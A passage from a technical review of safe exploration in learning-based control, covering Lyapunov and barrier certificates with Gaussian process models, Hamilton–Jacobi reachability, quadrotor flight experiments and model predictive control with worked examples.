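and c_n is the largest level at which every grid point passes. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that V(c_n) is then a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. A finer grid reduces the margin but takes more computation. It requires no further experiments, whereas only new measurements can reduce the uncertainty in u_n.

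### An example in one dimension

All of this is visible in a system simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that under its policy the system moves from x to

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³.

For small x the state roughly halves at each step. At x = 1 it stays put, and beyond 1 it diverges, so the true region of attraction is everything between −1 and 1. Take v(x) = |x|, so that a level set is an interval around zero. Suppose the model's prediction is exact, but the learner does not know this and uses a half-width of a·x². The uncertainty is then zero at the target and grows with distance from it, and a shrinks as data arrive.

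The largest possible distance of the next state from zero is 0.5|x| + 0.5|x|³ + a·x². This is less than |x| when x² + 2a|x| − 1 < 0, so the certified radius is

−a + √(a² + 1).

The radius is 0.24 at a = 2, 0.62 at a = 0.5, and 0.90 at a = 0.1, and it approaches the true radius of 1 as a goes to zero. Early data enlarge the region the most. Halving a from 2 to 1 increases the radius from 0.24 to 0.41, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds only 0.05. The true drop in v is 0.5|x|(1 − x²), which vanishes at the boundary, so the uncertainty must be smaller to certify points closer to it.

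We now add a grid with τ = 0.01. For |x| up to 1, the slope of f is at most 2 and the slope of v is 1. Since f already includes the action here, the constant is 2 + 1 = 3 and the margin is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03.

| Uncertainty a | Certified radius without a grid | Outer radius with τ = 0.01 | Check fails within this distance of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
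| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

Checking on a grid trims little from the outer edge of the region that passes when the model is good, but removes nearly all of that region when the model is poor. At a = 2, the check passes only between 0.11 and 0.13. A learner that starts with a rough model therefore needs its finest grid at the beginning, when the certified set is smallest.

Part of the loss comes from adding up worst cases. In this example, the change in v over one step never varies faster than 1 per unit of x, so a margin of 0.01 would have been enough. The general formula gives a constant of 3 because it doesn't account for v(x) and v(f(x)) rising together. In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues removed some of this excess margin by using local Lipschitz constants of v instead of a single global one, which they found greatly sped up exploration. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning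 Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) identifies Lipschitz bounds, discretisation and uncertainty envelopes as the causes of conservatism in this line of work, and in the table their effects compound.

The failure near the target has a different cause. Since v is never negative, it cannot fall by 0.03 from a state where it is only 0.02. No amount of data fixes this, and a finer grid shrinks the region where the condition fails without eliminating it. This matters because the convergence proof requires v to decrease throughout the level set.

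A separate local argument can fill this gap. In the example, the next state is at most |x|(0.5 + 0.5x² + a|x|) from zero. For a up to 2 and |x| up to 0.11, the factor in brackets is below 0.73, so every plausible system moves closer to the target. This works because the half-width shrinks faster than x. A GP can have this property only if the kernel encodes that g is zero at the target, since sensor noise would otherwise leave some uncertainty there. The 2016 study used the product of a linear kernel and a Matérn kernel, which has zero variance at the target. Near the target, its uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to distance, and the local argument still works if that growth is slow enough.

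Berkenkamp and colleagues instead rely on the seed in their 2017 analysis. They assume that the initial policy π_0 is stable there, and they start the intervals for its state-action pairs at values that already pass the check. Close to the target, these values can't be literally correct, because a next value below v(x) minus the margin would be negative. The starting intervals effectively mark the seed as proven by other means. They do this only for the actions of π_0, so a new policy must either take the same actions near the target or have its own local proof.

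### Choosing a measurement and a new policy

Once the learner has c_n, it finds the set S_n of experiments that it can run safely, which are all state-action pairs (x,u) with x in V(c_n) and u_n(x,u) ≤ c_n. As in the basic loop, a trial action may increase v as long as the system is certain to land in the certified set.

Suppose that in the one-dimensional example an action u is added to the next state, the certified policy is u = 0, and a = 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.62 (ignoring the grid). From x = 0.4, the policy takes the system to 0.23, give or take 0.08. An action of u = 0.3 would instead take it to between 0.45 and 0.61. This experiment is allowed because the system stays within the certified radius, even though v rises. From x = 0.6, the policy alone could take the system as far out as 0.59, so the largest safe outward action is only 0.03.

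The learner picks the pair in S_n with the widest interval for the next Lyapunov value. In the example, this pair is at the edge of the set, where a measurement also helps to certify the states just outside. The certified set limits which data the learner can collect, and the learner needs those data to enlarge the set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) builds on this mutual dependence with a framework for finding the largest safe zone and the most accurate model together.

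The learner can also use the new data to improve the policy. Let D_n be the set of state-action pairs that pass the decrease test with its margin. A policy with Lipschitz constant at most L_π is certified on V(c) if (x,π(x)) lies in D_n at every grid point x of V(c). In the idealised algorithm, the learner searches all these policies for the one that permits the largest c. The Lipschitz limit matters because a policy that changed abruptly between grid points could pass the test at every grid point and fail in between.

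### What Theorem 4 guarantees

The main result of the 2017 paper, its Theorem 4, covers this idealised algorithm. It assumes that g has a known norm bound and that β_n has the theoretical value from the previous section. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then hold together:

- At every update, V(c_n) lies inside the true region of attraction of π_n.
- Every pair in S_n leads to a next state inside that region, so no experiment causes a failure.
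- After a finite number of measurements, S_n contains everything that an oracle could have found with knowledge accurate to ε, and never anything that a perfectly informed oracle would reject.

The oracle is a hypothetical benchmark for the learner. It starts from the same seed and is given the Lipschitz constants and, for every state-action pair it may safely try, the next Lyapunov value to within ε. It uses the constants to bound the next value at neighbouring pairs, then picks the policy that can keep the system inside the largest level set. It adds the pairs whose next state stays in that set and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The learner has to reach the same pairs from noisy data.

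This is weaker than a guarantee of finding the whole region of attraction, because the oracle has to use the same v, grid and cautious Lipschitz constants as the learner. If v suits the system badly, both stop early and the theorem still holds. The proof also requires the learner to extend safety from pair to pair with the Lipschitz constant, as the oracle does, which is slower than using the GP's predictions for unvisited states.

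The theorem also assumes that the system can visit any state in V(c_n), because the proof works by shrinking the widest remaining interval, wherever it is. A real pendulum cannot reach every state in the set. To be near the right-hand edge and already swinging back fast, it would have had to come from farther right, outside the set. Only measurements at other states can reduce the uncertainty at such a state. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any safe exploration scheme in practice.

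### The version that ran on a pendulum

The idealised policy search can't be carried out exactly, so the practical algorithm uses gradient descent instead. The objective is the policy's expected cost plus a penalty wherever the worst-case decrease is too small. The learner then fixes the policy and computes c_n on the grid. It uses the GP's band directly at every grid point instead of extending safety by Lipschitz steps, and it tries only actions close to the current policy's, since distant ones are unlikely to help enlarge the set.

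These changes keep the safety guarantee, because the certificate does not depend on how the policy was found, but they lose the exploration guarantee. The set may stop growing early because the descent missed a policy that would have allowed a larger one.

In the simulated pendulum experiment, the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the cost-to-go served as the Lyapunov function. The learner began with the best policy for the prior model, whose mass was too low, so the policy was stable only in a small region around the upright position. After 50 measurements, the certified set was much larger and still lay inside the new policy's true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell, and the new policy performed far better than the initial one.

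The experiment shows that the loop can work with a neural network policy and little data. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because it used β = 2 instead of the theoretical value and covered only one simulated system with two state variables.

### The shape of the Lyapunov function

Even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and an infinitely fine grid, the certified set would usually be smaller than the true region of attraction, because it has to be a level set of v. Near upright, whether a pendulum with a weak motor can recover depends mostly on one combination of angle and angular velocity. A pendulum at 20° may recover if it is swinging inwards, while one at 10° that is swinging outwards fast cannot. The recoverable states therefore form a slanted band. An elliptical level set has to stop growing as soon as it touches the edge of the band anywhere, however much room is left along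 the band.

In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) proposed learning the shape of the Lyapunov function. They define it as v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network. This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and the structure of the network ensures that φ is zero only at the target. No layer has fewer outputs than inputs, each weight matrix contains a block of the form GᵀG + εI, and both this block and the activation functions map only zero to zero. So v is a valid Lyapunov candidate whatever weights training produces, and it only remains to check that v decreases along the system's trajectories.

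The method trains v to separate safe states from unsafe ones. It first certifies a level set on a grid, as above, then takes states from a somewhat larger level set and simulates them forwards for a number of steps. A state that ends up in the certified set is safe, since the system converges from there. Gradient descent reshapes v so that the level set includes more of the safe states and fewer of the others, with a heavy penalty wherever v fails to decrease. The method then certifies a new level set and repeats these steps.

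One experiment compared three Lyapunov functions for the same LQR controller on a pendulum with limited torque. After 18 rounds, the largest certified level set of the neural network covered most of the true region of attraction, and more of it than the ellipse from LQR theory did. The third function was a degree-six polynomial from sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. It yielded only a small set because the method cannot represent the torque limit, so the polynomial was optimised for a pendulum with unlimited torque.

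The certified set is not guaranteed to grow each round, and it can shrink if a training step stops v from decreasing at some states. Richards and colleagues saw this mostly near the target, where v flattens out, so they gave states there extra weight in training. The more important limitation for exploration is that they knew the dynamics, so they could simulate forwards from a state to see whether the system falls, without the risk of trying it on the machine. For unknown dynamics, they suggest running these simulations with the GP's mean prediction and using its confidence band for the certificate. This would be sound, because simulation errors could only worsen the shape of v without invalidating the certificate, but they did not test it.

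For known dynamics, the shape problem has since become much less severe. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together. It uses Zubov's theorem, which describes a function that is zero at the target and rises to 1 at the boundary of the true region of attraction. A network close to this function shows where the boundary is, so the method can draw training states from both sides. Random sampling would rarely find states inside the region, which for a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) filled less than 1% of the training domain at the end of training. A second stage searches for states where v fails to decrease and trains further so that v decreases there.

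The resulting regions had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Instead of a grid, Li and colleagues use a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole box of states at once. It ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a solver commonly used for such proofs. Their network is not exactly zero at the target, so they check the decrease only between a small inner level set and the outer one, which still leaves out the states nearest the target. Their proof also assumes known dynamics and so covers only one system. Safe exploration would need the same proof for every system within the confidence band.

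Huang and Han (2021), in *On Estimating the Probabilistic Region of Attraction for Partially Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, use a barrier function to relax the link between v and the boundary in another way. This function is positive inside the certified set and negative outside, and it cannot fall to zero along any path that starts inside. The Lyapunov function v still has to decrease throughout the set, which proves convergence, but the set's boundary no longer has to be a level set of v. The region certified with a barrier function is never smaller than the one certified by the Lyapunov function alone. They find both functions with sum-of-squares programming, which needs no grid but requires them to approximate the dynamics by polynomials first. They model the unknown part of the dynamics with a GP, but the inequality they solve contains only the GP's mean prediction and not the half-width.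 The certificate therefore holds for the learned model, and for the system itself only if the model's errors are small enough not to invalidate it.

### Adding a learned residual to a linear controller

Factories seldom have a cost-to-go function or a neural network policy to start from, but they often have a linear model of the process around its normal operating point. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues at ABB and KTH start from such a model in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026). The linear model, h(x,u) = Ax + Bu in continuous time, is the known part of the dynamics, and a GP learns the remainder g(x) while the process runs. The linear model must be stabilisable, meaning that some linear feedback makes it converge. That feedback is used to obtain a quadratic Lyapunov function.

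Instead of certifying a grid in advance, the controller checks the decrease at its present state only, at every sampling time. It looks for the action closest to the linear feedback that satisfies

∇v · (Ax + Bu + μ_n(x)) + β_n σ_n(x)‖∇v‖ + λv(x) ≤ s,

within the limits of the actuators. With s = 0, v falls at a rate of at least λv under every plausible residual. The inequality is linear in u, so the search is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve in real time. The slack s ensures that the program always has a solution, and a penalty keeps it at zero where possible.

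The theorem of Tonini and colleagues has four conditions. The linear feedback must reduce v by a fixed fraction per step on the linear model, the true residual must lie within the confidence band, and the discretization error and the state-estimation error must each have a known bound. If these conditions hold and the current state permits an action with s = 0, Tonini and colleagues conclude that the system stays among such states and within its constraints, with a probability assigned to each step. The failure probabilities of the steps add up over a long run, whereas the δ of the 2017 theorem covers the whole run.

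The proof is only a sketch, and it has a gap. A decrease in v keeps the system in its current level set, but it does not ensure that the next state also permits an action with s = 0 unless every state in that level set does. This is why the earlier methods check the whole level set before relying on it. If no action achieves s = 0, the program still returns an action with a positive s, and the theorem does not apply to that action.

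They tested the method in simulation on two systems. In the two-dimensional system, which had a quadratic residual, the certified set grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds while the prediction error fell by 97%. Nearly all of the growth came in the fourth round, when the set grew from 3,900 to 4,958 grid points and the error dropped from 1.11 to 0.23. Another 2,400 measurements then added less than 3%, a diminishing return similar to that in the one-dimensional example. No state or action violated a constraint.

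In the first three of those rounds, the model's 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test values. The experiment used a half-width of about 2.5 standard deviations, only slightly wider than those intervals, so the condition on the residual did not hold unless the misses all lay outside the certified set. The system stayed safe anyway, which suggests that this benchmark tolerates poorly calibrated intervals. Tonini and colleagues warn that intervals that are too narrow can make a certificate unreliable, and they recommend widening them by a factor estimated from held-out data.

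The other system was closer to industrial practice. Three connected water tanks drain through three valves, and each level has to stay between 45% and 87%. After 200 initial measurements near the steady state, the controller explored new water levels in five rounds, over about 2,000 simulated seconds, without violating these limits. Without the safety check, the third tank's level fell to 44.8% on its way to a target of 45.2%.

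The kernel again made a large difference to the 95% intervals. For the second tank, they contained only 54% of the test values with the squared exponential kernel, but 94% and nearly 100% with the two Matérn kernels. The exact GP was also too slow, taking 66.5 seconds per query when the controller has to act every second. An approximation that summarises the data with 20 to 30 representative points took about 0.03 seconds, but its intervals for the second tank contained only 83% of the test values. The theorems behind β_n apply to the exact GP, so if a plant needs the approximation, the intervals have to be calibrated on held-out data instead.

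## Enlarging a safe set found by reachability analysis

A level set of a Lyapunov function certifies that the system stays in the set and converges to the target. Exploration needs only the first guarantee. Reachability analysis does not require convergence or a Lyapunov function v supplied by an engineer. It computes the largest set of states from which some control keeps the system inside its constraints under every disturbance within a given bound.

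### The value function

In continuous time, the state changes at the rate h(x,u) + d, where h is the known part of the dynamics and the disturbance d is the error from everything the model leaves out. The analysis requires only a set D(x) that contains d at each state x.

Take a drone that moves only up and down and must not hit the floor. Suppose full thrust gives it a net upward acceleration of 4 m/s², and unmodelled forces can add or subtract up to 1.5 m/s². In the worst case it brakes at 2.5 m/s², so if it is falling at 2 m/s, it needs 2²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.8 m to stop. At that speed, it can always stop from a height of 1 m with at least 0.2 m to spare, but from 0.6 m no control is guaranteed to keep it from hitting the floor.

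The value function V generalises this clearance. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest constraint violation, with a negative sign if x violates a constraint. V(x) is the lowest value l takes on the path from x under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. For the drone falling at 2 m/s, V is 0.2 at a height of 1 m and −0.2 at 0.6 m. The safe set contains all states where V is zero or more.

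For most systems there is no simple formula for V, so a computer works backwards from a final time T. At T, V equals l, because no time remains for anything to go wrong. One short step earlier, the value at x is the smaller of l(x) and the value at the state the system reaches next, under the best control and the worst disturbance. If the computer repeats this for long enough, the values inside the safe set stop changing. For infinitely short steps, the rule becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

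min{ l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_{d∈D(x)} ∇V · (h(x,u) + d) } = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x).

The first term keeps V from exceeding l. The second term is the rate at which V changes along the path, which is zero as long as the closest approach to failure is still to come. The max–min part of the second term is the Hamiltonian. The backup policy takes the action that attains the maximum, so the computation produces both the certificate and the policy.

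*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the method, lists the ability to represent sets of arbitrary shape among its advantages. The drone's safe set has a curved lower edge, because the height the drone needs to avoid the floor grows with the square of its falling speed. An elliptical level set cannot follow that edge. Gusts that never die down would also prevent the drone from settling exactly at any point, so no Lyapunov function could decrease all the way to the target, even though the drone never comes near the floor.

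Dropping the convergence requirement can enlarge the certified set even when the certificate has to be a simple function. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, compared the best quadratic Lyapunov function for a two-dimensional system with the best quadratic barrier function, which on its own proves safety but not convergence. Going by their coefficients, both certified sets are ellipses and the barrier ellipse has about 65% more area. It can shift to where there is more room because, unlike the Lyapunov ellipse, it doesn't have to be centred on the target, where the Lyapunov function is zero.

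Finding the largest safe set takes a lot of computation because the usual solvers store V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used this approach in practice on systems with at most six state variables.

### Learning the disturbance bounds

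The size of the safe set depends on D(x). If data show that the unmodelled forces on the drone never exceed 0.5 m/s², the drone can always brake at 3.5 m/s² or more and stop within 0.57 m. The state at 0.6 m, which was outside the safe set before, is now inside it by 3 cm.

In 2014, Akametalu and colleagues used a GP to learn such bounds from flight data. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea further. The difference between the measured rate of change and h(x,u) gives a noisy measurement of d at each state the system visits. The GP turns these measurements into an interval μ_n(x) ± zσ_n(x), where z is set so that the interval contains d(x) with a chosen probability (95% in their experiments). Evaluating the interval at every grid point and solving the equation again gives a new safe set.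 Fisac and colleagues assume that the model error depends on the state but not on the action.

Inside the safe set, any learning algorithm may do whatever it likes:

- While V(x) > 0, apply the learner's action.
- Otherwise, apply the backup policy's action.

A continuous path can't leave the safe set without crossing its boundary, so intervening only at the boundary is enough to keep the system inside. Control engineers call this rule least-restrictive. The learning algorithm doesn't have to be modified or guaranteed to improve.

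The learned bounds are weak by the standards of the theorems behind β_n. A factor z of 1.96 covers each state separately, under the Bayesian reading, and Fisac and colleagues refit the kernel with every new batch of data. However, they prove that the bounds don't have to be right everywhere to keep the system safe. Suppose the system is at a state where V is 0.5, and the interval contains the true d at every state where V is exactly 0.3. The backup policy can then keep V from ever falling below 0.3, however wrong the model is elsewhere, because V would have to pass through 0.3 on the way down.

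### Retreating when measurements contradict the model

Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, and during that time new measurements may show that the old bounds were wrong. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a check that runs during flight. The controller updates the GP with the latest measurements and computes the probability that d at the current state still lies in the interval used to compute the safe set. If this probability falls below a threshold, the backup policy takes over, even if the system is far from the boundary.

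For a single component, the interval initially extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the prediction and contains the true value with 95% probability. If new data shift the prediction by one standard deviation without narrowing it, that probability drops to 83%. A shift of two standard deviations reduces it to 48%. The check relies on these shifts in the prediction because a GP's uncertainty doesn't depend on the observed values when the kernel is fixed.

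Once in control, the backup policy moves the system towards states with a higher V, so in effect the system retreats to a smaller safe set inside the old one. This is why Fisac and colleagues apply the action that raises V fastest, even though a smaller correction to the learner's action would be enough if the model were right. The learner regains control when the probability recovers, for example because the system has moved to a region where the model is more accurate.

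This check covers only the current state. Fisac and colleagues also describe a stronger check, which computes the probability that the bounds hold along an entire level set of V somewhere between the system and the boundary. If that probability stays high enough, it bounds the chance of remaining safe forever. But computing it requires a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at a time. All their flights used the check on the current state.

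The safe set can also shrink after an update. Fisac and colleagues replace the old bounds entirely, rather than keeping only the overlap of all confidence intervals as the 2017 Lyapunov method does. This lets later data correct an early mistake, but it can leave the system outside the new set, where the backup policy still acts but no longer has a guarantee.

### Three flights close to the floor

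Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors in a room with motion-capture cameras. An on-board controller kept each quadrotor level, so the safety analysis covered only height and vertical speed. The vehicle had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m while it learned to follow a reference height.

In the first flight, which Akametalu (2017) credits to the 2014 paper, the learner started in mid-air with all its weights at zero, so it commanded no thrust. The safe set was fixed and allowed for model errors of up to 1.5 m/s². The quadrotor dropped until it reached the boundary of the set, where the backup policy applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. It hovered there for a while, switching rapidly between the learner and the backup policy. After about 40 seconds the learner climbed, and after about 60 it roughly followed a path that alternated between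 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The frequent interventions slowed learning because they gave the algorithm little information about the effect of its own actions.

The second flight began with the same cautious bounds but updated them. A new safe set, computed from the first 10 seconds of data, was ready about 2 seconds later. It was too large because the GP had too little data to predict the disturbance well. The measurements soon came close to the limits of the GP's intervals, and the flight check repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the floor. A third set, computed from 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first, and the check did not need to intervene again. The vehicle stayed inside the final safe set throughout the flight, even before that set had been computed. This is good evidence that the flight check works, but the 95% intervals are rather poorly supported, since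 the first update based on them produced a safe set that was too large.

The third flight used a lighter quadrotor with bounds of 2 m/s², and a fan on the ground came on after about 45 seconds. The safe set was not updated. With the flight check, the quadrotor detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed above the affected region. Without it, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. The comparison isolates the effect of the check, but only in a system with two state variables and one kind of disturbance.

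### Updating the set in time

The computing time for a grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a drone with ten state variables, a grid with 50 points per variable would take about three million years at a millisecond per point. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) reduced this to minutes with three techniques.

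The most important speedup splits the system into parts. While the drone stays nearly level, its movements along the three axes don't affect each other, so the problem can be split into two with four variables and one with two. For such systems the result is exact. An update of the safe set then takes 3.1 hours. Starting from the previous value function instead of from l reduces that to 22 minutes. Solving the problem on a coarse grid first and starting the fine-grid computation from the result reduces it to 2 minutes. Earlier proofs show that a computation started this way converges to the exact safe set or to a smaller one.

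In a full simulation with wind, an update took 3.4 minutes on average because the same computer was running everything else. That is far too slow to respond to a gust. Herbert and colleagues therefore had the drone retreat to a smaller level set of the old value function, where the measurements still agreed with the old bounds, and wait there for the new set. With two state variables, an update after a change in the wind took 0.7 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a full recomputation. The GP had learned that the wind pushed the drone away from the floor, so the new set allowed it to fly low again.

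*A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, by Shih, Meier and Rai, avoids solving the equation on the robot. It learns a safe policy in simulation, starts with a conservative safe set and updates that set as the robot gathers data. Other researchers train neural networks to approximate the value function directly from experience. Ganai and colleagues list examples with up to 112 state variables, but such a network only estimates the safe set, so it can't certify anything without a bound on its errors.

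### Growing a barrier certificate

A barrier function is cheaper than the full value function because it does not have to describe the largest safe set. Wang and colleagues look for a function b that is positive inside the certified set and zero on its boundary. At every state in the set, some action must satisfy

∇b · (h(x,u) + μ_n(x)) − β|∇b|σ_n(x) + λb(x) ≥ 0.

The first two terms are the lowest rate of change of b that the GP's intervals allow, so b can fall at a rate of at most λb. The learner can therefore move outwards almost freely when it is far inside the set, but b cannot fall on the boundary, where it is zero. The Lyapunov controller for industrial processes in the previous section does not allow such outward movement, because it requires v to decrease at every step.

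As usual, the learner always measures at the most uncertain state in the certified set. An ordinary controller proposes actions to reach that state, and a quadratic program replaces each one with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. These corrections can begin before the vehicle reaches the boundary, whereas the controller switched abruptly in the first quadrotor flight.

Wang and colleagues also reduce the computation needed to check the inequality on a grid. If a state passes with ten times the margin needed to cover a radius of τ around it, the same check covers a radius of 10τ, so the grid needs to be fine only where the margin is small.

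The method still assumes that some controller can drive the system to any state the learner chooses. Wang and colleagues state that the inequality holds throughout the set with probability 1 − δ, but they suggest a β of 2 or 3 based on confidence at a single state, which doesn't support a claim about all states at once. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor.

### A safe set without a nominal model

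All these methods start from a known model h. The method that Oh and colleagues published in November 2026 can do without one. It builds on the fact that the dynamics enter the Hamilton–Jacobi equation only through the Hamiltonian, which without a separate disturbance is

H(x,p) = max_u p · f(x,u), where p = ∇V.

If the computer solves the equation with something smaller than H, the resulting V is too low everywhere, and the safe set lies inside the true one. So it is enough to find a lower bound on H. Oh and colleagues use

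Ĥ(x,p) = max_u { p · μ_n(x,u) − β√(pᵀΣ_n(x,u)p) },

where μ_n now predicts the whole of f and Σ_n is the GP's covariance matrix. The square root is the standard deviation of p · f(x,u), the rate at which V changes under the action u. This is the usual confidence half-width, but only in the direction that matters for safety. Unlike in the quadrotor studies, the uncertainty can depend on the action.

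To choose β, they consider M, the largest error of the GP anywhere, measured in its own standard deviations. If β is at least M, the safe set is correct. Their first choice is

β = E[M] + √(2 ln(1/Δ)),

where E[M] is the expected value of M given the data and Δ is the allowed probability of failure. In theory, this is valid over the whole continuous range of states and actions. For the second choice, the computer draws 1,000 random functions from the GP, finds the largest error of each on the solver's grid and sorts the results. For Δ = 0.1, β is the 901st smallest. This choice is valid only on the grid.

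They tested both on a system with two state variables that they had drawn from the GP's own prior. The task was to avoid a forbidden region for one unit of time, and the GP had 100 noise-free observations. These are the shares of the true safe set that the method recovered:

| Allowed failure probability Δ | β for the continuous domain | Share recovered | β for the grid | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
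| 0.5 | 5.48 | 69.8% | 4.26 | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 6.45 | 63.0% | 4.73 | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.33 | 54.5% | 5.32 | 70.9% |
| 0.001 | 8.02 | 48.7% | 5.63 | 68.3% |

The first choice is very cautious. With Δ = 0.5, its bounds held for 99.7% of the random functions, when 50% would have been enough. However, the values in the table differ slightly from those in the theorem, because Oh and colleagues estimated E[M] on the grid, where the largest error can be no larger than it is over the whole domain.

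An older version of the method uses a Lipschitz constant instead of a GP. It recovered 51.3%, slightly more than the most cautious setting in the table, but only because Oh and colleagues had computed the constant from the true dynamics. On a second system, with random polynomial dynamics and 50 observations, the older version recovered 11.4%. The GP version recovered about 92% with the grid-based β and either of two smooth kernels, and 57% with a rougher Matérn kernel.

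None of this is exploration yet. The method certifies a set from data that somebody has already collected, and in the first test the observations were spread over a square of which about half was forbidden. An exploring system could not have collected them. A loop built on this method would have to:

- start from a safe seed and take all its data from inside the current safe set
- choose the next measurement and reach it safely
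- allow for sensor noise
- guarantee safety beyond the single unit of time in the test, so that the system can keep running
- divide the failure probability among all updates, since Δ applies to one data set.

### Where enlargement stops

Even a loop with all these parts will eventually stop enlarging the safe set. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, from February 2026, analyses where this happens. It uses a simpler setting with discrete time and no noise, and its practical algorithm needs a finite number of states and actions. The model assigns to each state-action pair a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that satisfy the constraints and whose possible next states each have at least one action that forms a pair in the zone.

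The method, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps. The first computes the largest feasible zone under the current model by solving a discrete counterpart of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, in which the worst possible next state replaces the disturbance. In the second, the system tries every state–action pair in the zone and records the true next state. For each pair outside the zone, the learner then rules out any next state that a function with Lipschitz constant L could not produce given the known transitions.

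The paper proves that the sets of possible next states never grow and that the zone never shrinks. If neither changes in a round, they are in equilibrium, meaning that the zone is the largest the model permits and more data from the zone would not make the model more accurate. With finitely many states and actions, they reach equilibrium after finitely many rounds. The paper also proves that a zone can grow only if the learner can rule out possible next states outside it, which requires some continuity assumption.

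The equilibrium can be much smaller than the largest zone under the true dynamics. Take the one-dimensional system from the previous section, which moves from x to 0.5x + 0.5x³ and is safe up to a radius of 1. Suppose the learner knows the dynamics exactly up to radius r. A state at a distance s beyond r can move at most to f(r) + L·s. The zone can therefore grow by s if

s ≤ 0.5r(1 − r²)/(L − 1).

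Now suppose the zone can grow only in steps of 0.05, as on a grid. With the true constant, L = 2, a seed of radius 0.15 grows to 0.95. With L = 4, the same seed doesn't grow, but one of radius 0.35 grows to 0.80.

The paper's experiments show the same sensitivity, though no run violated a constraint. On a double integrator, a point mass controlled by its acceleration, the method found the entire maximum zone in 8 rounds with L set to the true constant, 1.73. With L = 1.9 it took 10 rounds, but with L = 2 it found only 1% of the zone. It also found almost nothing when the initial model contained no exactly known region around the target. On a pendulum, it stopped after 14 rounds with 52% of the maximum zone. A larger seed raised this to 63%, and raising L from 3 to 4 cut it to 9%. On a unicycle steering around an obstacle, it found 96% in 10 rounds.

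These systems are small, and in the double-integrator test the initial uncertainty sets were centred on the true next state, which a real model would not provide. Trying every pair would take thousands of experiments, each from a freely chosen state. Finding every next state the learner could delete is NP-hard. The practical algorithm uses a faster test that misses some of them, so the pendulum may have stopped short of its equilibrium.

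When L is unknown, the paper recommends starting with a high estimate and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop, because data from inside the zone can reveal that an estimate is too low there but can't show whether the dynamics become steeper just outside.

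## Leaving the safe set with a planned way back

All the methods so far keep the system inside a set certified in advance, and they enlarge that set by repeating the proof for all its states. But the system can safely leave the certified set if, before every action, the controller has a backup trajectory. This is a planned sequence of actions that returns the system to the set under every plausible model without violating a constraint on the way.

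Suppose a car has a backup policy that holds it near the middle of its lane at low speed. To enter a bend slightly faster than it ever has, the car needs only one plan for braking and returning to the middle of the lane, rather than a certificate for every speed and position on the road. The plan has to work for every level of grip that is plausible under the model. The car will rarely complete this plan, because a moment later the controller searches for a new one from the car's new position.

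The states from which the controller can find a backup trajectory form an implicit safe set. The controller tests at each step whether the system will still be in this set, without computing the whole set. The implicit safe set grows as the model's uncertainty falls, even if the terminal set, the certified set in which every plan must end, stays the same.

Unlike the Lyapunov methods, this approach needs a chain of predictions. But the chain can be short because it only has to reach the terminal set, where the backup policy keeps the system safe at all later steps.

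Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeMPC in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), and Koller and colleagues extended it in 2019. SafeMPC is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short trajectory, applies its first action and plans again at the next step.

### Predicting a set of states

The controller starts from a known state, but after one uncertain step it has to predict from a set of possible states. SafeMPC represents this set by an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q, containing all x with (x − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − p) ≤ 1. For each action u, it computes a new ellipsoid that contains every state the system could reach from the old one.

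The centre moves to h(p,u) + μ_n(p,u), the model's prediction. To see what happens to the other states, SafeMPC treats h as linear near the centre, with slope A. This turns the shape matrix Q into AQAᵀ, which is again an ellipsoid. In each component, the true next state can then differ from this approximation by at most

β_n σ_n(p,u) + L_g l + ½ L_∇h l²,

where l is the greatest distance from the centre to any state in the old ellipsoid. The first term is the usual confidence half-width at the centre. The second allows for g being different elsewhere in the ellipsoid, and L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g. The third covers the curvature of h, and L_∇h limits how fast the slope of h can change.

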